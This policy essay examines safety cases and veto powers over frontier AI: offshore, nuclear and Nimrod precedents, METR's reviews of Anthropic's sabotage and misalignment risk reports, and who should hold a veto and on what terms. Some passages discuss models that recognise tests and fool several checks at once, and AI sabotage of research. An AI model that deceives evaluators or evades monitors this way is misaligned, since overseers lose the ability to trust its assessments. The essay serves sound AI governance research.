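None of the four reasons is very strong alone, so the claim depends on how independent they are. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model has a 20 percent chance of being badly misaligned before it goes through four checks. Each check misses misalignment half the time and never raises a false alarm. If the checks make independent mistakes, a model that passes all four has about a 1.5 percent chance of being misaligned. If a model that fools one check fools them all, the chance is about 11 percent. A model that recognises tests might fool all four, so a reviewer should ask which mistakes could undermine several pieces of evidence at once.

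Writing a safety case, checking it, and deciding whether it is good enough are separate tasks. The developer nearly always writes the case, because its engineers know the system best. A checker may find serious errors and still have no say in the decision. The person who decides may rely heavily on other people's checks, as the FAA relies on those done by aircraft makers' employees.

### Offshore platforms after Piper Alpha

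On 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the British North Sea, started a pump without knowing that the previous shift had removed its safety valve. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 people died. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found that government inspections of the platform had been superficial. In 1990 he recommended that operators be required to show that they had identified and controlled the major hazards on each platform.

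Regulations that took effect in 1993 made it illegal to run a North Sea platform without a safety case that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, had accepted. Operators of existing platforms had until November 1995, so they could keep running them while HSE reviewed their cases. Acceptance means that HSE is satisfied with the operator's approach to controlling the risks. It does not guarantee that the platform is safe. The operator must follow the procedures in its case and get HSE to accept any material change to it.

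No accident on a platform in British waters has since been nearly as severe as Piper Alpha. But there had been only one disaster of that size before the rules changed, so the absence of another is weak evidence that the new rules worked. Operators also fitted better valves for shutting off pipelines in those years, which would have helped under any regime. Norway's regulator gives consent for particular activities without formally accepting safety cases, and Norway has not had a comparable platform disaster since 1980.

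Oil and gas leaks are more common than disasters, so they are better evidence. HSE counted well over a hundred major or significant leaks a year around 2000, 61 in the year to March 2009, and 85 in the next. Leaks did decline, but this came years after HSE had accepted the first safety cases, while inspectors were pressing operators specifically about leaks. In 2007 HSE also reported widespread neglect of maintenance after inspecting about a hundred installations. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, complained in 2011 that hardly anyone had tested whether safety cases work better than other methods. The offshore record is consistent with a substantial benefit from acceptance, but too much else changed to isolate its effect.

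### Nuclear consent, one stage at a time

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) makes such decisions repeatedly during the life of a plant. Each licensed site operates under 36 standard conditions, which require safety cases for every stage from design to dismantling. ONR can also set hold points that the operator may not pass without its consent, for example between two stages of construction or before a reactor restarts after a periodic shutdown.

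In March 2018 the energy company EDF shut down a reactor at Hunterston B in Scotland for inspection and found more cracks in its graphite core than the existing safety case allowed. EDF then had to show that the reactor could shut down safely in a severe earthquake. In August 2020 ONR let it restart for about six months of operation. The time limit allowed ONR to accept a narrower claim than "this reactor is safe" and to reassess the core after it had aged a little more.

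Britain has had no comparable reactor accident since the Windscale fire of 1957, which happened before the licensing system existed. Such accidents are so rare that this too is weak evidence. Smaller failures still occur. In 2005, staff at Sellafield discovered that about 83 cubic metres of dissolved nuclear fuel had leaked unnoticed from a broken pipe over several months. A sealed concrete cell contained the leak, and a court fined the operator £500,000 for breaking its licence conditions.

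### Nimrod

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all fourteen people on board died. Leaking fuel had probably reached a hot air duct. Less than two years earlier, BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the aircraft to identify dangers of this kind.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the Nimrod Review, concluded in 2009 that the Nimrod's safety case had missed the danger because nobody involved expected to find one. The aircraft had flown for more than thirty years, so they assumed it was "safe anyway" and treated the case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. QinetiQ, a defence company acting as independent adviser, supported the sign-off without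 properly checking BAE's work. The Ministry of Defence team that managed the aircraft then accepted the case.

The Nimrod safety case passed through all three roles, so adding an acceptance stage is not enough. The people who decided whether to accept it belonged to the organisation that wanted to keep the aircraft flying.

| System | Who writes the case | Who checks it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
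| North Sea platform | The operator | HSE, with independent specialists checking critical equipment | HSE |
| Nuclear reactor | The operator | The operator's independent reviewers, then ONR | ONR |
| Nimrod | BAE Systems | QinetiQ | The ministry's own Nimrod team |
| Anthropic's risk reports | Anthropic | METR, by agreement | Anthropic |

Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be shorter and written by people who know the aircraft. He also proposed renaming them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe. AI developers could easily make the same mistake, because a company that has already announced a launch date needs its safety case to conclude that the system is safe to release.

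### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR started with a trial run, its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which examined Anthropic's argument that two of its models posed a very low, but not negligible, risk of sabotage. Both organisations revised their documents during the exchange. METR acknowledged that its methods would not have worked against a developer trying to game the review.

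Criticism has since led to further revisions. In March 2026, METR (2026) published reviews of two successive versions of a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the second. In May, METR found that a separate Anthropic report from February did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used models, but the sample was small and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably. The argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but still found the evidence for it inadequate.

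The terms of these reviews have varied. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the misalignment case in the August report using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic, whose argument was under review, held the only veto in the process, which was the right to block publication of the review. It didn't use the veto and redacted nothing.

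The dispute over the August report's other main case, on automated research, was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have before. In the public report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

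This disagreement was narrower than it sounds. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR accepted that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

METR's separate assessment of 5 November looked at October instead of July. Most of its team thought Anthropic's models were improving at clearly defined tasks at about twice the pace before October 2025, though 1.3 or three times would not have surprised them. They subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the increase. Readers could not check that judgment because of the redactions. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, agreed with many of the conclusions and acknowledged this drawback.

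Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in a prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom. Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Its policy allows this, which is sensible because measurements of finished models lag behind the research that produced them. But Anthropic did not say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected, and its forecasts for those models were redacted.

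### If Anthropic had needed METR's acceptance

METR's decision on the August case would have depended on the standard for acceptance. METR would presumably have accepted the case if it only had to agree that catastrophe was unlikely. If it had to find every important statement adequately supported, it would probably have sent back the section on automated research, and Anthropic would have changed a sentence. UK offshore regulation is closer to the second standard because the operator has to demonstrate safety, so HSE can reject a poor argument for a platform that may well be safe.

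METR could have caught the misleading sentence in August by comparing the public report with the private one, but its deeper work took much longer. Anthropic gave it access from 12 August to 29 October, and METR published its findings twelve weeks after the access began. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 during those twelve weeks. If every release had required METR to accept the company's latest safety case, Anthropic might have had to delay that model until November, although METR thought the risk from the July models was low.

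Requiring METR's acceptance would also have changed little without consequences for crossing the threshold. Under its policy, Anthropic now plans to record critical AI development work, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and models, do more security research, and test alignment more systematically. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own. Had METR rejected the August case and declared the threshold crossed, Anthropic's planned work might have started about three months earlier, but no training run would have stopped.

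METR's acceptance of the safety case would not have let the public see the missing evidence either. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full audit reports to a company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, and giving the public a summary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Either proposal would let officials with legal authority see why METR reached its conclusions.

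### Judging a case without a settled method

METR's main estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was 1.9, based on a combined score from many benchmarks. Under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An overseer that had to accept or reject the claim that acceleration was below two could therefore have justified either decision by its choice of statistical model. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) took METR's report to mean that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but was writing personally, and had not seen the redacted evidence.

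This supports Westover's objection that nobody knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Nuclear engineers can test graphite samples and calculate how a cracked core would move in an earthquake, but nobody has an equivalent calculation for whether a model would sabotage research.

An overseer can recognise a bad safety case more reliably than it can certify a good one. METR, for example, could tell that a small staff survey was weak evidence without knowing the true level of risk. It is reasonable to let an overseer reject a case for defects it can name, such as a missing test, a contradiction between two versions, or several pieces of evidence that depend on one untested assumption. But a developer can fix every named defect and still be wrong about the model, so passing review should count as permission to proceed and not be advertised as proof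 of safety.

The objection has less force for narrow claims, because testers can attack a filter or try to steal a model's weights and report how far they got. Requiring an overseer's acceptance is easier to defend when a developer claims that its safeguards stop a novice from getting help with a pathogen than when it claims that its model is aligned.

### Acceptance, answered dissent or an audit

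Anthropic could have published its August report on time if METR's rights had been limited to publishing its dissent and receiving an answer. Anthropic's revisions in March suggest that a developer that cares about its reputation will respond. But a developer can answer without changing anything, as Meta did when it told its Oversight Board that it was still "assessing feasibility". A useful rule would set a deadline for the developer to either correct the safety case or give evidence against the criticism, and would prevent the developer from blocking publication of the dissent.

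Auditors could instead check whether a developer did what its case described. Anthropic's August report has an appendix on how it monitors internal use, including automated review of records and isolated test environments. An auditor could establish whether those systems were running on a given day without settling any argument about alignment. But auditors who checked only compliance, and not the reasoning in the case, would have missed the fault in the Nimrod case, because the hot duct would still have been next to the fuel even if maintenance crews had followed every procedure BAE wrote down.

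For a broad safety case about a whole company, the best of these three designs at present is to have overseers publish their objections and require the company to answer them. This makes errors visible without requiring anyone to certify what they cannot measure. Overseers' acceptance should be required only for narrow cases about steps that are hard to undo, such as publishing weights. Compliance audits should accompany both designs, because even a good case is useless if the company ignores it.

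### Who answers for an accepted case

Acceptance can make everyone involved feel less responsible. BAE expected its customer to raise objections, the customer relied on QinetiQ, and QinetiQ assumed that BAE had done competent work. An AI developer might similarly stop looking for faults once an evaluator has accepted its safety case, or tell a court after an accident that the evaluator had accepted it.

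British law partly addresses this by leaving the legal duty with the operator after acceptance, and AI law could do the same. Lawmakers should be particularly cautious about reducing penalties for companies with accepted cases, because the developer supplies most of the evidence. Schwartzstein and Shleifer's argument for rewarding compliance might support such reductions. The overseer also needs some protection, because officials who expect to be blamed for every accident involving an accepted model will reject safe models to protect themselves.

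### How acceptance becomes a veto

Under Belfield's plan for training runs, developers might at first only get comments on their safety case, and later need a regulator's approval. The safety case could be the same at both stages, but at the later stage the regulator would stop the run by rejecting it.

Requiring an accepted safety case is an approval requirement, and it can give the overseer a veto over any decision. If a law forbids the sale of a model without an accepted case, the overseer can block the launch by rejecting the case. If the case must also cover employees' use of the model, the overseer can stop that too. If a single case covered the whole company, one rejection could halt training, internal use and sales together, even if the overseer had doubts about only one of them.

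The danger grows if acceptance can lapse, as audit findings would under the proposal by Brundage and colleagues. If a model needed an accepted safety case to stay on sale, a change in the software around it could immediately make the service illegal, even though no one had decided it was dangerous. A legislature should therefore write a separate safety case requirement for each decision it wants an overseer to control. It should also state whether the developer may continue while the overseer reads a revised case, as North Sea operators could until November 1995.

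## Who should hold a veto, and its limits

A law that lets someone block a launch, a training run or the publication of weights must specify who holds that power and on what terms. The main candidates are a government agency, an industry-funded body under public supervision, licensed private evaluators, a committee tied to the developer, and an international body.

Nguyen and colleagues list five unsolved problems for a new AI overseer. It has to be independent of the companies, protect findings that are national security secrets, and win the trust of the public and of allied governments. It also needs people who can test models and guaranteed access to those models. The fifth problem is that nobody has a settled way to measure what a frontier model can do. This affects all the candidates equally, so the choice between them depends on the other four.

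| Holder | Independence | Expertise | Access to secrets | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Far from developers, close to the president | Struggles to match industry salaries | Can compel developers and handle classified material | Answers to elected officials, but of one country |
| Industry-funded body | Depends on its board and its funding | Can pay well | Needs a legal right of access and security clearances | Weak abroad and with a sceptical public |
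| Licensed private evaluators | Developers may look for a lenient one | Often specialised | Usually see what the developer allows | Weak without a public body behind them |
| Committee tied to the developer | Weakest | Can question the company's engineers | Sees company secrets, but few government ones | Weak |
| International body | Far from any one company or government | Could recruit worldwide | Governments are unlikely to share much | Strongest, if the major powers join |

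### A government agency or an industry body

The usual model for an industry body is FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. Hassabis modelled his proposal on it. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Senator Dave McCormick as supporters of the idea.

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) gives the most detailed design. Thomas argues that any agency will follow the party in power, because the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will. Thomas instead proposes a private nonprofit board, which would be harder to control. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, and each new governor would need majority support from both groups. Governors would serve for more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

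A levy on companies that supply computing power would fund the oversight body. No single developer could then threaten to stop paying for it, as Meta could with its Oversight Board. The body could also offer engineers about $1 million a year, which Congress does not let agencies do.

The argument about pay is stronger than the one about independence. In Thomas's design, a government agency still approves the body's rules and budget and can veto new governors, so a determined president could pressure the board through the agency. Nguyen and colleagues add that independent governors can develop conflicts of interest over time. They also expect a body with early access to every developer's models to become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

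Allied governments may not accept an American body that industry pays for, so Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats on it for them. Some Americans dislike such bodies too. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) recalls that the outlet had published a case a year earlier for abolishing them as opaque and unaccountable. The article supports one for AI, mainly because federal rulemaking is slow. Speed is a good reason to let outside experts update the tests, but it matters less in deciding who should sign a refusal.

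### Evaluators, company committees and an international body

In August 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a proposal for several specialised private evaluators instead of one large body. Evaluators of hacking risks would answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and evaluators of biological risks would answer to the health department. CAISI would set a minimum standard for all of them. Competition might produce better tests, but the article concedes that developers could look for the most lenient evaluator, a problem the FDA once feared with commercial ethics committees.

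Private evaluators also depend on developers for access, which they usually get one release at a time under a confidentiality agreement. Nguyen and colleagues propose covering funding and access in the same multi-year contract, so that a developer could not quietly withdraw either.

A committee like OpenAI's can learn of a plan before any outsider does, which makes it a useful extra check. But the public has little reason to accept its approval as final when the plan poses a risk to everyone.

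An international body's veto would probably carry more weight abroad than an American agency's. But Thomas points out that foreign nationals cannot get the American clearances needed for the most sensitive tests, those of a model's hacking and biological abilities. So an international body could more easily agree on general rules than judge individual models.

### Political and commercial misuse

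A government agency seems best suited to hold a veto when it comes to handling secrets and having legal authority, but it is also the easiest holder for politicians to misuse. In October, Londoño (2026) complained in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that policymakers had hurried to restrain AI companies while the government's own power to punish them had few clear limits. Londoño, who also writes for the Cato Institute, thinks this endangers constitutionally protected speech.

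The James Madison Institute warns that any regulatory choke point will become a political tool, and points to voluntary testing by CAISI as an alternative. But the lack of a formal veto did not stop officials from using export rules to force Anthropic's models off the market in June.

In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, published in July, Londoño (2026) expects an agency that vets models to favour established companies and punish those that politicians dislike. He still considers the informal system worse, because an agency set up by Congress would have to publish its reasons and hear appeals. Under the informal system, Anthropic had to negotiate in private over a fault that another private organisation had reported.

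The Center for American Progress proposes that Congress give the president temporary power to restrict models. The government would have to disclose each use, companies could go to court, and Congress might be able to override the decision. These limits would apply whatever legal authority officials relied on, so officials could not avoid them by going back to export rules. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that a statute would give companies a standard to cite and courts a standard to enforce, though it could not stop a later administration from behaving differently.

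Officials could also misuse the power to approve models. The Center imagines them secretly demanding changes to what a model says about politics before approving its release, and notes that the administration has already issued an order against "woke AI". A statute could guard against this by letting officials impose only conditions that reduce a named danger.

Commercial misuse is harder to spot. Thomas expects an industry body to enforce its rules, partly because each developer wants its rivals scrutinised. The same motive could produce exaggerated complaints, or rules that favour the largest member. Thomas would have developers jointly elect industry governors instead of giving each company a seat. If a competitor's complaint leads to a refusal, the overseer should also tell the refused developer which competitor complained.

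### What the US Constitution allows

In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers agree on wages and hours that bound their smaller rivals. Four years later it upheld a revised law under which boards of producers could only propose prices, and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) explains that these cases led to the rule that a private body may help regulate only under a federal agency with authority over it.

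The agency's review does not have to be very strict. In 2025 the Court upheld an arrangement in which a private company estimates the costs of a telecommunications fund and the Federal Communications Commission then sets what each carrier pays. The Court found it sufficient that the company's proposals had no effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given".

Federal appeals courts disagree about whether a private body may act first and face government review later. Congress created a private authority, overseen by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), to police doping and safety in horseracing. The Fifth Circuit found the authority's enforcement powers unconstitutional because it can investigate, fine and sue without asking the FTC first. The authority's penalties normally take effect at once, so an accused person may settle before any review. The Sixth Circuit upheld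 the law because the FTC can review penalties and could write rules requiring the authority to get permission first. The challenge in that case was to the whole law, so it could succeed only if no use of the law would be valid. As of 8 September 2026, the Supreme Court had been asked to hear both cases but had not decided whether to do so.

The proposals for AI differ on the same point. Thomas would let the industry body enforce its own rules, with appeals to the supervising agency and then to a court. The Cato Institute article proposes that private bodies test and recommend, while an agency either decides whether to block a model or reviews the private body's decision before it takes effect. It cites a preliminary ruling that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast procedure before federal officials had reviewed the case. While the law is unsettled, the Cato Institute's version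 is safer, and it need not be much slower, since an agency can adopt a good recommendation the day it arrives.

Giving an agency the veto also raises a free speech problem. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a licence to release a model as an "administrative prior restraint", meaning a permission that someone needs before speaking. Such a scheme must set clear standards, decide promptly, allow court review and require the government to justify a refusal. Courts waive these safeguards for rules that regulate only the time, place and manner of speech, whatever its content.

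It is unclear whether courts would treat safety tests as regulating conduct or speech. A test of whether a model tries to gain power looks like a test of conduct, but a test of whether it will write instructions for a biological weapon concerns the content of its answers. For the second kind, a court might require a narrowly drawn rule that serves a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think such a rule could survive. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods, without requiring proof that the groups planned an imminent attack on the United States. Some judges may find the loss of control over AI too speculative by comparison, so a veto limited to a few concrete dangers would be easier to defend.

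Londoño is more pessimistic about speech than Mark and Scher are, but they disagree less than it seems. Londoño is attacking a scheme that has neither congressional authorisation nor safeguards, while Mark and Scher are defending one that has both.

### The terms of a veto

The same overseer can be harmless or overbearing depending on its procedure.

| Choice | Terms that favour the developer | Terms that favour the overseer |
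|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | The overseer must show danger | The developer must show safety |
| Silence | The model goes ahead at the deadline | The model waits |
| Time limit | A fixed number of days | As long as testing takes |
| Reasons | Written, with the evidence | A bare refusal |
| During an appeal | The model stays available | The model stays closed |
| Emergency use | Only after a court agrees | At once, with a court hearing later |
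| Expiry | The refusal lapses unless the overseer renews it | The refusal lasts until someone lifts it |
| Wrongful refusal | The government pays compensation | The developer bears the loss |

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is weak. Suppose tests leave a 10 percent chance that a model's weights are dangerous. An overseer that had to prove danger would probably lose, but so would a developer that had to prove safety. In Mark and Scher's account, companies must demonstrate safety to get approval, and the government must justify a refusal. A law could reconcile these burdens by requiring the developer to supply the test results and the overseer to defend any refusal in court.

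The standard of proof should also vary with the decision. In the earlier invented example of a very useful new service, wrongly refusing it lost 100 units, and refusing a dangerous one prevented 300 units of harm, so refusal is worthwhile once the chance of danger exceeds 25 percent. For published weights with no equal, the figures were 20 and 1,000, which puts the threshold at about 2 percent. A "more likely than not" standard would be too lenient in both cases.

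If a release stays blocked until the overseer responds, officials can punish a company by ignoring its application, and the company has no decision to appeal. A compromise between this rule and automatic permission would let the developer open the model to vetted users at the deadline, but to no one else until the overseer decides.

Written reasons expose favouritism, but they can also show readers how to misuse a model. Nguyen and colleagues suggest three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous abilities. A judge with clearance could read all three.

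A right of appeal does little for a developer whose model is obsolete by the time it wins. Under Thomas's plan, unresolved disputes can go to the industry body's board, then the supervising agency, then a federal court. The Cato Institute article proposes that Congress set deadlines for the agency, send appeals to a designated court, and decide in advance whether a model can be used with temporary safeguards in the meantime. The rule on temporary use may matter more to a developer than the appeal itself. In an emergency, the overseer should be able to act first, provided it gives reasons within days and its order expires as quickly as one under the FRONTIER Act would.

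Requiring an overseer to compensate developers for wrongful refusals could make it reluctant to refuse. If a mistaken refusal cost a developer $50 million and CAISI had to pay it from its much smaller budget, its officials would have a strong incentive to approve almost anything. CAISI would owe nothing for the harm done by a dangerous model it had allowed. It is also hard to prove that a model nobody has used would have been safe. A reasonable rule would be for the Treasury to pay when a court finds that officials acted for an unlawful reason, and for developers to bear the cost of honest mistakes.

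### Several vetoes at once

The Atlantic Council wants Congress to define each agency's role instead of choosing one lead agency for AI. This makes sense for testing, because intelligence agencies and standards bodies know different things, but giving each of them a veto would be risky. With the error rates used earlier, moving from one veto to three independent vetoes would raise the share of dangerous releases stopped from 60 percent to about 94 percent, but it would also raise the share of safe releases stopped from 10 percent to 27 percent.

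Each veto holder can also demand concessions in exchange for approval. If two of three agencies have approved a launch worth $100 million to a developer, the third can ask for a great deal, including things unrelated to safety. A single holder can do this too, as the Commerce Department did in June when it obtained promises about future models.

When governments disagree about a release, the consequences depend on whether the developer wants to offer a service or publish model weights. A developer can offer a service in one country and not in another, so a government's refusal mostly affects customers in that country. Published weights can be copied across borders, so one government's approval can make them available to everyone.

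Thomas would keep uncertified foreign models off American cloud services. In the long run he favours Google's idea that each country should test its own companies' models and recognise the others' approvals. This would spare developers repeated tests, but every country would then depend on the tests of its most lenient partner.

### Shared control of AI chips

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) examine shared vetoes for a proposed technology. Each AI chip would carry a second processor that enforces agreed rules on how people use the chip. Major states or groups of states would act as approvers, and all of them would have to sign any change to the rules. Each version of the rules would expire after, say, three months, so that nobody could keep using an old one.

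Suppose the three approvers are the United States, China and a group of other countries. Two of them want a stricter limit on training and the third refuses. If the old rules then expired, all the chips would lock. Any approver could therefore refuse to sign until it won concessions, and one that had secretly unlocked its own chips could shut down everyone else's.

Aarne and Petrie's remedy is to let a majority extend the existing rules, so that a refusal blocks the change but the chips keep working. Two of the three approvers could still withhold an extension to pressure the third. Letting any one approver grant the extension would be worse in another way, because an approver could sign stricter rules in public and secretly extend the looser ones for its own data centres.

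Requiring unanimous approval also lets the approver most willing to take risks decide how strict the rules can be. Voting would avoid this, but major states would probably insist on having enough votes to block a change. If a change needed 75 votes out of 100, a state with 26 could still veto it.

The other remedy is a set of fallback rules, which Aarne and Petrie compare to a bill of rights. When the current rules expired, each chip would switch to permanent, more restrictive ones. These would always allow small computations, and might allow most ordinary uses of AI while stopping frontier research. A deadlock would then be much less damaging, and a state that refused to sign would have less bargaining power. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that early versions of the technology probably could not do this, and that major states would not accept a lasting ban on their frontier research.

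A law on releases could use the same idea without special chips. If two agencies disagreed about a new model, customers could keep using the old one and vetted defenders could use the new one until the agencies settled the matter. But some people may want a deadlock to stop everything. Aarne and Petrie note that one could defend an industry-wide veto by arguing that frontier AI development affects everyone and should need the consent of all major powers.

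### How a veto changes who gets the job

People who choose an overseer will consider how much power the post carries. A company might appoint a stubborn expert to an advisory post but prefer someone more agreeable for a post with the power to stop a launch. A fair comparison of the two posts has to account for who would fill them, and the stubborn adviser may do more good than the agreeable overseer with a veto.

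Suppose the expert would notice 70 percent of dangerous releases and persuade managers to stop half of those, preventing 35 percent in total. The agreeable veto holder would notice 30 percent and block all of those, which is slightly worse. The veto holder would do better if managers listened to the expert less than about 43 percent of the time. The same expert with a veto would stop all 70 percent, so the argument applies only if adding the veto changes who is appointed.

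Critics can still be appointed to bodies that hold a veto. OpenAI's committee has one, and Paul Christiano, an open critic of the industry's approach to risk, joined it. The pressure to choose compliant overseers is probably strongest where the developer alone fills the post. Thomas's plan could create a milder form of it, since industry governors could reject any independent candidate they feared. After an accident, politicians might make the opposite mistake and appoint someone who refuses everything.

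Outside appointment and long fixed terms would help. Another solution is to split the work between an expert adviser, who would examine the model and publish a recommendation, and an agency official, who would hold the veto and have to respond to the recommendation in writing. A compliant official could still approve a dangerous model, but would have to overrule the adviser's public warning.
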